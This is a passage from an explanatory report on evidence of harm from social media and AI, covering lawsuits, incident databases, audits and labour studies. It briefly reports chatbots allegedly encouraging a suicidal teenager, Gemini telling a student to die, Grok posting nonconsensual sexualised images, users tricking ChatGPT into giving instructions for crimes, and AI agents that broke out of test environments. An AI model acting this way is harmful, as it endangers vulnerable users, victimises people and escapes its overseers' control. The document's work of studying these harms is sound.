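Authors who sue over the copying itself have no difficulty with standing, but they may still need evidence of harm. A developer can defend unlicensed copying as "fair use", and a main factor is whether the copying damages the market for the original. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria thought that models could flood the market with competing books, and that this would often make unlicensed training illegal. But he ruled for Meta against 13 authors because they had presented almost no evidence that this was happening to their books. Other authors with sales figures could still win.

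### The Los Angeles verdict

Kaley G.M., a 20-year-old Californian who sued four social media companies in a state court in 2023, had to prove that the companies had caused her depression. Standing was not the obstacle, because depression is clearly an injury.

Kaley started using YouTube at six and Instagram at about nine, according to Axios' *Meta and YouTube found negligent in landmark social media addiction trial*. She said that she became addicted and that this led to depression, anxiety and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap, settled before the trial, but Instagram's owner, Meta, and YouTube's owner, Google, did not.

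A US law known as Section 230 protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. Kaley's lawyers therefore argued that the apps were defectively designed products. The Los Angeles Times' *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses* reports that they pointed to endless feeds, videos that start by themselves and filters that beautify faces. The companies objected throughout that this was really a complaint about content. They have a point, since an endless feed would probably keep few children awake if its content didn't interest them. But the companies chose to make the feeds endless, and could have built ones that stop.

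On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. It held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%, which would make their shares $4.2 million and $1.8 million if the split applies to the whole sum. The percentages divide the blame between the two companies. They add up to 100%, which leaves out any other causes in her life, so they don't measure how much of her depression came from Instagram.

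The jury found that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing her harm. California's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. The test also helps with preemption, the problem that the stolen golf clubs raised. If two careless campers start separate fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire would have been enough, each camper can say that the house would have burned anyway, but a jury can still find that both fires were substantial factors.

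Meta responded that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". That is consistent with much of the research on teenagers in general, but it is a weak answer to the verdict, because the jury didn't have to find that Instagram was the only cause, or even the main one.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in early June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube followed on 13 July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). The companies were to present their arguments later, and these are likely to include one about the line between design and content. An appeal court could reverse the verdict on that point without doubting that Instagram made Kaley ill.

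One day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. The state had brought the case, and its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, alleged that features of the platforms allowed predators to exploit children. Meta said it would appeal that verdict too.

The New Mexico sum is more than 60 times the Los Angeles one, but this doesn't mean the jury found 60 times as much harm. Compensation is supposed to match a victim's loss, while a penalty punishes a company for breaking the law and depends on how violations are counted and the amount set for each. The New Mexico case is close to the kind of lawsuit that Citron and Solove recommend when nobody can calculate individual losses.

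### Deaths after chatbot use

Families have brought similar claims against AI companies after relatives who used chatbots killed themselves. Megan Garcia, from Florida, sued Character Technologies and Google in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son had died that February after spending months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users converse with fictional characters. She alleged that the app had drawn him into an emotional and sexualised dependence and lacked adequate protection for children.

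In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about design, and declined at that stage to rule that a chatbot's output is protected speech. A judge who considers a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy. Conway had heard no evidence about what caused the boy's death, so her ruling was not a finding against the company, though some people took it as one.

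Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several others, so no jury will decide them. A settlement is poor evidence of what happened, because a company may have good reason to pay even if it thinks it did nothing wrong. Suppose its lawyers expect a trial to cost $3 million and see a 10% chance of losing $50 million. Settling for less than $8 million would then be cheaper on average than going to trial. A company that knew it was at fault might also settle, to keep its documents private.

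Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam took his own life. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, saying that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had bypassed its safeguards and that he had thought about suicide long before he used it. Both accounts are claims rather than court findings, however detailed and shocking the complaint is.

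Chatbot cases are unusual because the company may have a timestamped record of every word its product sent the user. In Kaley's trial, nobody could reconstruct exactly what she had seen over more than ten years. A chatbot record can establish what the system did, and often whether a better-designed one would have ended the conversation or alerted somebody, but not what the user would have done without it. A teenager who is already suicidal is more likely to talk to a chatbot about suicide, and the same problem affects surveys of lonely teenagers and their phones.

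### One plaintiff and a whole population

A jury in a civil case decides whether something is more likely than not. Population studies can contribute to that decision, but they seldom settle it. If exposure to a product multiplies the rate of an illness by R, and does so only by adding new cases, the share of exposed patients who owe their illness to it is:

share of cases due to the product = (R − 1) ÷ R

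If a product doubles the rate of an illness, it causes half of the cases among its users. A product must therefore more than double the rate before statistics alone make it the likelier explanation for a randomly chosen patient's illness. A federal appeals court used this reasoning in 1995 when it rejected claims that a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects. The Spanish estimate that full fibre coverage would raise girls' hospital diagnoses by 34.5% implies that the coverage would cause about 26% of the resulting total. A girl with no other evidence would therefore lose her case, even if fibre coverage had caused her diagnosis.

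Kaley therefore needed evidence about herself, which makes her verdict almost useless for estimating how many other people Instagram has harmed. Her case was a bellwether, tried early to indicate how thousands of similar lawsuits might end. The plaintiffs in these lawsuits are not a random sample of users, since people who enjoyed Instagram or never noticed any effect have no reason to sue.

A verdict for the companies would have been equally uninformative, because it could have meant either that this plaintiff's depression had other causes or that her evidence fell just short of the standard of proof. That standard also allows many mistakes. If juries found for plaintiffs in 1,000 cases and were 60% sure each time, they could expect about 400 of those verdicts to be wrong, and nobody would know which ones.

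Thousands of verdicts for plaintiffs could be correct even if the average effects of social media are as small as experiments have found. If social media had made 5,000 American plaintiffs seriously ill, they would be one in 4,000 of 20 million teenage users. Verdicts also can't show how many other people were harmed but never sued.

The evidence from a trial can be more informative about the population than the verdict. Kaley's lawyers said that Meta's and Google's internal documents showed executives knew their platforms were hurting children, though this is only one side's description. The companies can run experiments on millions of users that outside researchers can't. If a company's tests found that a feature kept children awake, the result would apply to far more children than the one in court.

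## Databases of AI incidents

Databases of AI incidents collect short records of thousands of cases so that engineers and regulators can see what has already gone wrong. Three of them are public, and all three depend heavily on press reports: the AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit group; the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies); and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

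### From news story to incident

Early entries in the AI Incident Database came from relevant links in the first three pages of Google search results, excluding anything hypothetical or harmless. Anyone can now submit a case, and the database encourages people to do so even when they doubt that the case qualifies.

Editors then decide what to admit. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event, harm or near harm, an identifiable AI system that helped to cause it, and at least one source that supports the essentials. To judge whether the system helped to cause the harm, editors ask, much as CSET does, whether the harm would probably have happened without the system. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. Editors record a case in which a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the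 power, but usually not one in which the robot detects the fault and stops itself. They also leave out errors that stay inside a test, though the AI agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 would qualify because they reached real companies.

Editors record public allegations, including unconfirmed ones, and use words such as "reportedly" where the facts are in dispute. An entry may therefore rest on anything from a court's findings to an untested complaint. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 entries, concludes that some uncertainty of this kind is unavoidable.

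People also choose the entries in the AIAAIC Repository by hand. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* describes AI incident databases as relying mainly on reports from the public, volunteers who enter the data, and irregular donations.

The OECD's monitor uses software instead. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and irrelevant stories, first from a summary of the event and then from each article. If the two results differ, the monitor uses the most common label among the articles. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor to determine whether they belong together. The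 OECD doesn't check whether the articles are accurate.

Duplicates arise mainly because an incident can stay in the news for years. Suppose a robotaxi hits a cyclist in March and she sues in October. Editors at the AI Incident Database would add reports of the lawsuit to the entry for the March crash. The OECD's software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A famous crash with a long legal aftermath could therefore be counted several times, and an obscure one once or not at all.

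### Merging the databases

*Whose Risks Count?*, a November 2026 preprint by Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, merged the three databases. The researchers joined records that shared an identifier or a web link, and used software to find others with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other. They then used a language model to identify which records described the same incident. They instructed it to keep records apart when a match was uncertain, because wrongly merging two incidents would erase one of them, which is worse than leaving a duplicate.

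The result was 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, with 2,872 from the two hand-picked databases and 6,129 from the OECD's monitor alone. Some duplicates probably remain, since the cyclist's October lawsuit could easily fall outside the 45-day window. The total may therefore be higher than the number of separate events recorded, and it certainly leaves out some of the harm that AI has done.

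One study examined whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm that their AI systems later cause. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. The study used 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used an AI system involved in an incident. Only 2,230 of the 9,001 incidents involved a registered company, and 1,901 of those had suitable filings from both before and after the incident.

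A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, gave each incident one of 24 risk types, such as discrimination or security weaknesses, and labelled passages about AI in the filings with the same types. It had to support every label with an exact quotation. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, relabelled a tenth of the incidents, and a person labelled 100 incidents and 100 passages. Agreement between the person's labels and Opus's, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.92 on the incidents and 0.89 on the passages. The two models' labels for who had deployed a system agreed less, with kappas of 0.66 to 0.84.

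The human check is more reassuring, because two models from the same developer may make the same mistakes. However, it covered only about 1% of the incidents.

### What companies told investors

In half of the matched incidents (950), the companies did not disclose that type of risk either before the incident or in their next filing. In 845, they disclosed it both times, in 99 only afterwards, and in 7 only beforehand.

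In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die after the student asked for help with homework. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had listed "harmful content" among the risks of its AI in its annual report that January, so Allmendinger and colleagues count the incident as covered. Also in November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, which threatened their income and press freedom. Allmendinger and colleagues count this incident as missed because Alphabet's filings named no risk of that type before or after it.

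An incident can be covered without the company reporting it. Alphabet's next annual report added a legal risk about people's rights over their own image but left its language on harmful content unchanged. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of all 1,901 incidents.

Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, in which an AI system malfunctions, gives false information or comes under attack. They had done so for 2% of harms to society (4 of 169 incidents), a category that covers propaganda and mass surveillance, damage to the supply of reliable information, and the concentration of power or benefits in a few hands.

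The researchers' explanation is that companies disclose a harm in their filings when somebody can make them pay for it. A driver whose car crashes can sue, but a Turkish reader with fewer newspapers to choose from has no obvious claim against Google. Fraud fits the explanation too, since Section 230 largely shields platforms from liability for scam advertisements, and companies had failed to disclose the risk in 42% of fraud incidents. The study did not measure costs, though, so it can't show whether the undisclosed harms cost the companies nothing or the companies didn't report the costs.

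The 2% figure also depends on how finely the risks are divided. When the researchers used 7 broad categories instead of 24 types, companies had disclosed the risk behind about 42% of the harms to society and, as before, 67% of the system failures. Under the broad categories, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers counts as a warning about damage to the supply of news. That seems too generous, since an investor who read the warning would have learned nothing about the danger to Turkish newspapers. Still, the existence of the gap is clearly more certain than its exact size.

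The share of incidents with an undisclosed type of risk fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies seem to have reacted more to the release of ChatGPT than to their own mistakes. Of the 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a type of risk, only 6% came within a year of a similar incident at the same company. Disclosure of harms to society has hardly improved, with 96% still undisclosed since 2024.

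These findings do not describe AI incidents in general. The matched sample excludes OpenAI because it is private, although the databases link it to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Malicious use makes up 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the matched ones. A company that did not disclose a risk did not necessarily break the law, because a harm can be serious for its victims but too small to matter to Alphabet's shareholders.

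### Six mechanisms of harm

Incident records are useful for learning how harm happens. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) identified six mechanisms from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database that CSET had annotated. It then checked the mechanisms against a random sample of 200 incidents.

| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | Apps that turn photographs of real women into fake nudes |
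| Misuse | A user does harm with a system meant for something else | Users of the forum 4chan imitated celebrities' voices in hateful recordings |
| Attack | Someone exploits a weakness in the system | Users tricked ChatGPT into giving instructions for crimes |
| AI failure | The system makes errors, breaks down or gives biased results | An Arkansas algorithm miscalculated hours of home care for over 19% of the disabled people in a programme |
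| Failed oversight | The people in charge don't catch the system's mistakes | Software flagged 97% of recordings of an English test as suspicious, and reviewers still ruled more than half of those invalid |
| Integration harm | A working system has bad side effects where it is used | Starbucks' scheduling software kept changing workers' shifts at short notice |

Integration harm is the easiest to overlook because it can happen even when the software works correctly. Chicago's police installed ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire. The system led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before, and officers took longer to reach people who had called 911. More accurate microphones might reduce false alarms, but officers responding to real ones would still be unavailable for other calls.

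AI failure was the most common mechanism in the random sample, accounting for 89 of 200 incidents. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell whether somebody had misused an ordinary system or built a harmful one, because outsiders seldom know which model was involved. Those 48 cases give little guidance on preventing similar incidents, since a company can block misuse of its own model but can do little about one that a criminal has built.

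Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far depended only weakly on how capable a model is, since many of her cases involve simple, single-purpose software. These cases show that simple systems can be dangerous too. They are weaker evidence about relative risk, because scheduling and scoring software has been in use for much longer than chatbots, and the database doesn't record how often people used either. The database also counts a ruined reputation and a death as one incident each.

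### What the databases miss

Journalists prefer events that are striking or already in the news. Hoffmann therefore suspects that the AI Incident Database contains too few integration harms compared with misuse of generative AI. Allmendinger and colleagues add that all three databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. The OECD tries to balance countries when it selects articles for its summaries, but it can only summarise published articles. If an algorithm wrongly cuts people's benefits in a country where newspapers are weak or afraid of the government, the case may never appear in the databases, making the country look safer than one with a free press.

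Slow and diffuse harms are even harder to record because they don't happen as separate events. Hoffmann mentions the energy that AI consumes, students who rely on it too much and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. Atherton and McGregor also tell editors to file a report as an "issue", not an incident, if it describes a statistical disparity but no identifiable events. A chatbot study as careful as the Italian broadband research would therefore not count as an incident, because it couldn't identify individual patients, but a newspaper story about one teenager might. The rule is sensible for a catalogue of events, but it excludes some of the best evidence of harm.

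Entries can also represent very different numbers of victims. The AI Incident Database has at least 11 entries for wrongful arrests caused by faulty face recognition, but editors can record a whole campaign or continuing episode as one incident, however many people it affects. An episode like the suspect English tests, which led the British government to cancel thousands of visas, can therefore count the same as one wrongful arrest.

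### Incidents without a denominator

One well-documented entry can establish that a kind of harm occurs. A lawsuit forced the Arkansas state agency and its supplier to inspect the software, which revealed the errors, so it is not speculative that a faulty algorithm can deprive disabled people of care. However many entries the database has, it can't establish how common such errors are, because it doesn't record how many decisions similar algorithms got right.

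The same problem affects trends, because the number of incidents can rise while the rate per use falls. Hoffmann writes that AI incidents have surged in recent years, which suggests to her that efforts to prevent harm may be falling short. But if a database gains 200 incidents in one year and 300 in the next, while people's use of AI grows from 1 billion tasks to 3 billion, the rate of recorded incidents falls from 200 per billion tasks to 100. If the database catches the same share of incidents each year, more people were harmed in the second year, even though each use was safer on average. The total matters more to a government paying for hospitals or compensation, and the rate matters more to someone deciding whether to use the system.

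In practice the share that reaches the database will change too:

recorded incidents = number of uses × incidents per use × share that the database records

| | Recorded | Share recorded | True number | Incidents per billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 200 | 10% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Second year, same share | 300 | 10% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Second year, share halves | 300 | 5% | 6,000 | 2,000 |
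| Second year, share doubles | 300 | 20% | 1,500 | 500 |

Depending on how press coverage has changed, the same 300 entries are consistent with AI being as dangerous per use as before or four times safer. Coverage may fall as reporters lose interest in common incidents, such as lawyers submitting invented citations to courts, or rise after a scandal prompts them to look for more. The databases also change their methods. In November 2024 the OECD replaced the software that classifies its incidents, and it has been reclassifying older ones since.

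The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* partly avoids the problem by comparing the share of coverage each of 14 themes receives. But a theme's share can fall while the harm grows if journalists become more interested in something else.

A proper incident rate requires a measure of use and a nearly complete count of incidents. Aviation has both, because airlines know how far they carry passengers and fatal crashes seldom go unnoticed. Safety researchers can therefore calculate deaths per passenger mile, and the AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in this rate since 1970.

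Hoffmann recommends mandatory incident reporting, which would make the records less dependent on the press. EU law already requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Even with a complete list of incidents, researchers couldn't calculate an incident rate unless companies also disclosed how much people use their systems.

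## Audits, official inquiries and population statistics on AI harm

Investigators who can demand an organisation's records can find decisions the press never reported. They can also repeat a calculation to check whether it was wrong, which gives stronger evidence of what caused a harm than a news report does.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 and tried to recover supposed welfare overpayments, some dating back to 2010–11. It relied heavily on "income averaging", as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) explains. A person's benefit depended on their income each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave income for the whole year. The software divided that figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

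Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in six months, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other six months of the year, correctly reporting no income. Averaged over the year, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that amount in every fortnight of her claim, and the government sends her a bill. To contest it, she has to find payslips that may be several years old.

According to *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a royal commission, the government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. It pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, which may include people who received letters but no debt.

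The Federal Court found the Robodebt scheme unlawful in late 2019. The government settled a class action in 2020 and cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the Royal Commission's summary. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, heard 115 witnesses. In her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, she called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable".

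Anyone with the student's payslips can redo her calculation and show that averaging created the debt. The total measures harm less exactly, because some recipients probably did owe the government something. People's distress is even harder to add up, though many described it to the commission.

Robodebt's method of dividing by 26 isn't AI on any useful definition, although the scheme often appears in lists of AI scandals. CSET left the kidney formula out of its count of AI harms for the same reason. Robodebt did so much damage because it was large and no official checked the results. Staff had previously examined about 20,000 such discrepancies a year, and the automated scheme at times sent out about that many letters in a week. A law against AI would not have applied to the scheme, but requiring officials to have evidence of a debt before demanding payment would have stopped it.

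### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority's risk model is easier to classify as AI because it learned from past cases which benefit claims were likely to contain errors. It then gave each new claim a score. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authorities had breached basic principles of the rule of law and unjustly accused many parents of fraud, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service*. The government resigned. A second inquiry reported in 2024. Its findings included that tens of thousands of parents were accused and that dual nationality counted as a risk factor, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

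The model's role is less clear than that of averaging in Robodebt. The model sent claims with high scores to officials, but the officials stopped payments. They also interpreted the law as allowing them to reclaim a whole year's benefit over a missing document. Other families came under suspicion because officials were investigating their childcare agency, regardless of how the model scored their claims. So although the Dutch system was more like AI than Robodebt was, it probably caused a smaller share of the harm.

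Compensation payments are a poor guide to how many parents were harmed. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, June 2026) summarised an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which had spoken to seven people closely involved. They said the finance ministry had paid €30,000 or more to at least 20,000 parents who were not victims. If they are right, at least €600 million went to the wrong people. The ministry had left genuine victims waiting for years and had good reason to pay quickly.

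### How an audit finds discrimination

Benefit claimants can see the bills they receive, but patients whom software does not select for extra care may never learn they were considered. Auditors therefore have to look for this harm in the scores of a whole group of patients.

The standard example is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019), which examined an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The study used medical records from one large hospital to compare black and white patients who had the same risk score from the algorithm. If the score measured need equally well for both groups, these patients should have been about equally ill. But at the score that automatically put patients forward for the programme, black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white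 patients had 3.8.

The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost, without using race, and its predictions were fairly accurate. But the hospital spent about $1,800 a year less on a black patient than on a white patient with the same number of conditions, so the algorithm rated black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a mixture of health and cost instead, the bias fell by 84%, which shows that most of it was avoidable. The audit established who missed out on extra care, but not how many of them became more ill as a result.

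Auditors who can't get medical or employment records can change only the name on otherwise identical applications, as in the hiring-tool test described earlier. An, Huang and colleagues had five language models score about 361,000 fictional CVs for *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025). The models gave higher scores to women and lower scores to black men, enough to change a candidate's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points.

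In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found larger differences, of up to 12%, when they added realistic details about the employer. The models favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men. Names affected the scores in both audits, but the results differ on whether black men were disadvantaged, so a statement such as "AI discriminates against black applicants" needs to specify the model and the instructions. Developers have since replaced most of the models in both audits, so an employer who uses a newer one can't rely on either result.

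### From a false match to an arrest

Face recognition is easier to audit because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. In December 2025 Britain's Home Office published tests of the software that police were using to search their national database of custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory had searched for people who weren't in the database, so every match was false. At one setting, the software produced a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of black people. For black women the figure was 9.9%.

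The damage from a false match depends on what the police do next. Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail in 2025 after face recognition linked her to a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. She said she had never been there, and her bank records placed her more than 1,000 miles away at the time. The software was a but-for cause of her jailing, because the police would have had no reason to suspect her without the match. It would have taken them an afternoon to check where she had been, and their failure to do so was also a but-for cause.

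In January 2025 the *Washington Post* counted eight people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a face-recognition match, and found that officers had skipped basic checks in these cases. The true number is almost certainly higher, because police often don't tell defendants that they used the software. Nobody knows whether face recognition has increased wrongful arrests overall, since mistaken eyewitnesses have always caused them too.

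### Fake sexual images

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. Grok published the results from its own account, so unlike with most fakes, it was clear which system had made them.

The *New York Times* estimated that Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days, of which at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based its estimate on a sample of 20,000 images and counted men and children as well as women. Both estimates count images rather than victims, and one woman may appear in dozens of images. Other images may show invented people or users who asked for an altered picture of themselves.

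X restricted the feature in January after regulators in several countries intervened. Grok could still draw and edit other pictures, so the product lost very little when the harm was removed. A determined harasser could still use one of the many websites that offer to do the same thing to a photograph, but he would have to find one and circulate the picture himself, whereas Grok had been posting it under the woman's own message.

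The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 3,440 AI-made videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Its analysts may have become better at finding them, but that is unlikely to explain more than a small part of the increase.

### What share of fraud involves AI?

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports from people who have lost money online. For 2025 it recorded losses of nearly $21 billion across about a million complaints. About 22,000 of the complaints (roughly 2%) contained information about AI, and they accounted for about $893 million (roughly 4%) of the recorded losses.

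Both percentages depend mainly on what victims noticed. Someone who receives a fluent email can't tell whether a language model wrote it, so many cases must be missing. But someone who loses their savings to a fake "AI trading robot" may mention AI even if the fraudster used none. The average loss in the AI complaints was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. This may be because AI makes fraud more profitable, or because people who lose more try harder to find out how it happened.

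Even a perfect count of frauds that used AI wouldn't measure AI's marginal risk, since some of the criminals would have succeeded without it. The 4% figure is best read as a sign that AI fraud has become common enough for an official body to count.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Economists can measure employment much more accurately than fraud, and still can't agree on what AI has done to it.

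Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, an American payroll company. They followed firms with a total of 3.5 to 5 million employees from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five groups according to how far language models could take over or speed up their tasks. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers that each set of occupations had at the start, one now has 89 and the other 110:

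shortfall = 1 − (89 ÷ 110) = 19%

Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in other occupations, so it would be wrong to report that 19% of young workers in exposed jobs have lost them. Employment of the whole age group in these firms fell by only about 2%. Older workers in exposed jobs show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

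The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people for these jobs, not because they dismissed more. The people harmed are therefore those who would have got a job offer without AI, and they have no way of knowing they were harmed.

One finding does point towards AI as a cause of falling employment among young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on requests to its Claude models to separate occupations where users mostly hand over whole tasks from those where they mostly want help. Young people's employment declined in the first group and showed no similar pattern in the second.

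The next table gives the gap in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for other explanations. The data come from firms with records going back to 2018.

| Adjusted for | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Working from home | 15.2 |
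| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, while adjusting for rising interest rates, a popular alternative explanation, barely changes it. With all three adjustments, the margin of error runs from a shortfall of about 19 points to a gain of about 3.

Whether to adjust for education depends on what one thinks AI does. If the pandemic disrupted students' learning and left new graduates less prepared, employers would have hired fewer of them even without AI, and the adjustment rightly removes that effect. But if language models are best at the kind of knowledge people learn at college, the adjustment also removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the results with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range, which seems fair.

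The firms in the ADP records may also be unusual. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13.2 points in those records but 2.2 points in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources closely match for professional, information and financial services, and differ mostly in education, health and public administration. The evidence for a decline is therefore stronger for young office workers than for young workers in general. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not estimates of what AI caused.

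### The remote-work explanation

Lambert and Schindler argue in *The Broken Ladder* (2026) that working from home caused a fall in junior hiring that economists have blamed on AI. Junior employees need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, both of which are harder at a distance, so a firm whose staff work from home has less reason to hire them. The jobs that people can do from home are also largely the ones that AI can help with. When occupations are ranked on each of these measures, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they were identical.

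Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they analysed AI and remote work separately, greater exposure to each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they analysed the two together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They estimate that about one in 20 financial analyst vacancies now goes to a senior worker but would have gone to a junior one if hiring in the occupation had changed as it did in carpentry.

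The timing also supports their explanation. The Harvard economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring began falling in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it. Deming's title suggests how the two causes could work together, since a machine can more easily do a junior's tasks once they are assigned in written messages and returned as files.

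When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could on the ADP records, AI exposure still predicted a decline. The differences in data might matter, since one study identifies junior workers by age and the other by position and work history. The most useful evidence comes from the few occupations that are hard to do from home but involve many tasks AI can do, such as bank teller, receptionist and filing clerk. Even among jobs that are hard to do from home, young people's employment grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher, which remote work can't readily explain.

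The gap has also kept widening. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, fell back to their 2018–19 relative position by November 2022, and have since dropped about 17 points below it. A correction after a hiring boom should have stopped at the old level. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs, but the evidence doesn't show by how much, and remote work may well account for more of the decline.

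### No spike in graduate unemployment

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work, compared with earlier summers. Unemployment should have jumped if AI were shutting graduates out of work altogether. The data, from the government's monthly household survey, also showed no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate but didn't change the conclusion. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations that people can do from home.

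This result and the 19% gap can both be true. A computer science graduate who takes a warehouse job because she can't find one in programming is worse off but not unemployed. Payroll records would show one fewer young programmer and perhaps one more young warehouse worker. The household survey is also much smaller than ADP's records, so it could miss a modest effect confined to a few occupations. Fairlie and Wu's result is good evidence against mass graduate unemployment, but it doesn't show much about whether graduates are getting worse jobs.

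Other studies have also had mixed results. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) describes research in which job advertisements for occupations exposed to AI declined after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports on a study of more than 21,000 American firms, which found that entry-level employment at the firms that invested most in AI grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted it. The economist Anders Humlum cites the study as evidence against pessimism about entry-level work. However, a firm that is already growing can afford both more software and more staff, which weakens this evidence.

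Freelance work shows AI's effect on jobs sooner, because clients can stop commissioning articles as soon as they start using a chatbot. Bengio and colleagues report that writing jobs on one online platform fell by 2% within four months of ChatGPT's release and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2%, while other research found that demand for machine-learning programmers rose by 24%. Remote work is unlikely to explain these changes, because these freelancers were already working remotely.

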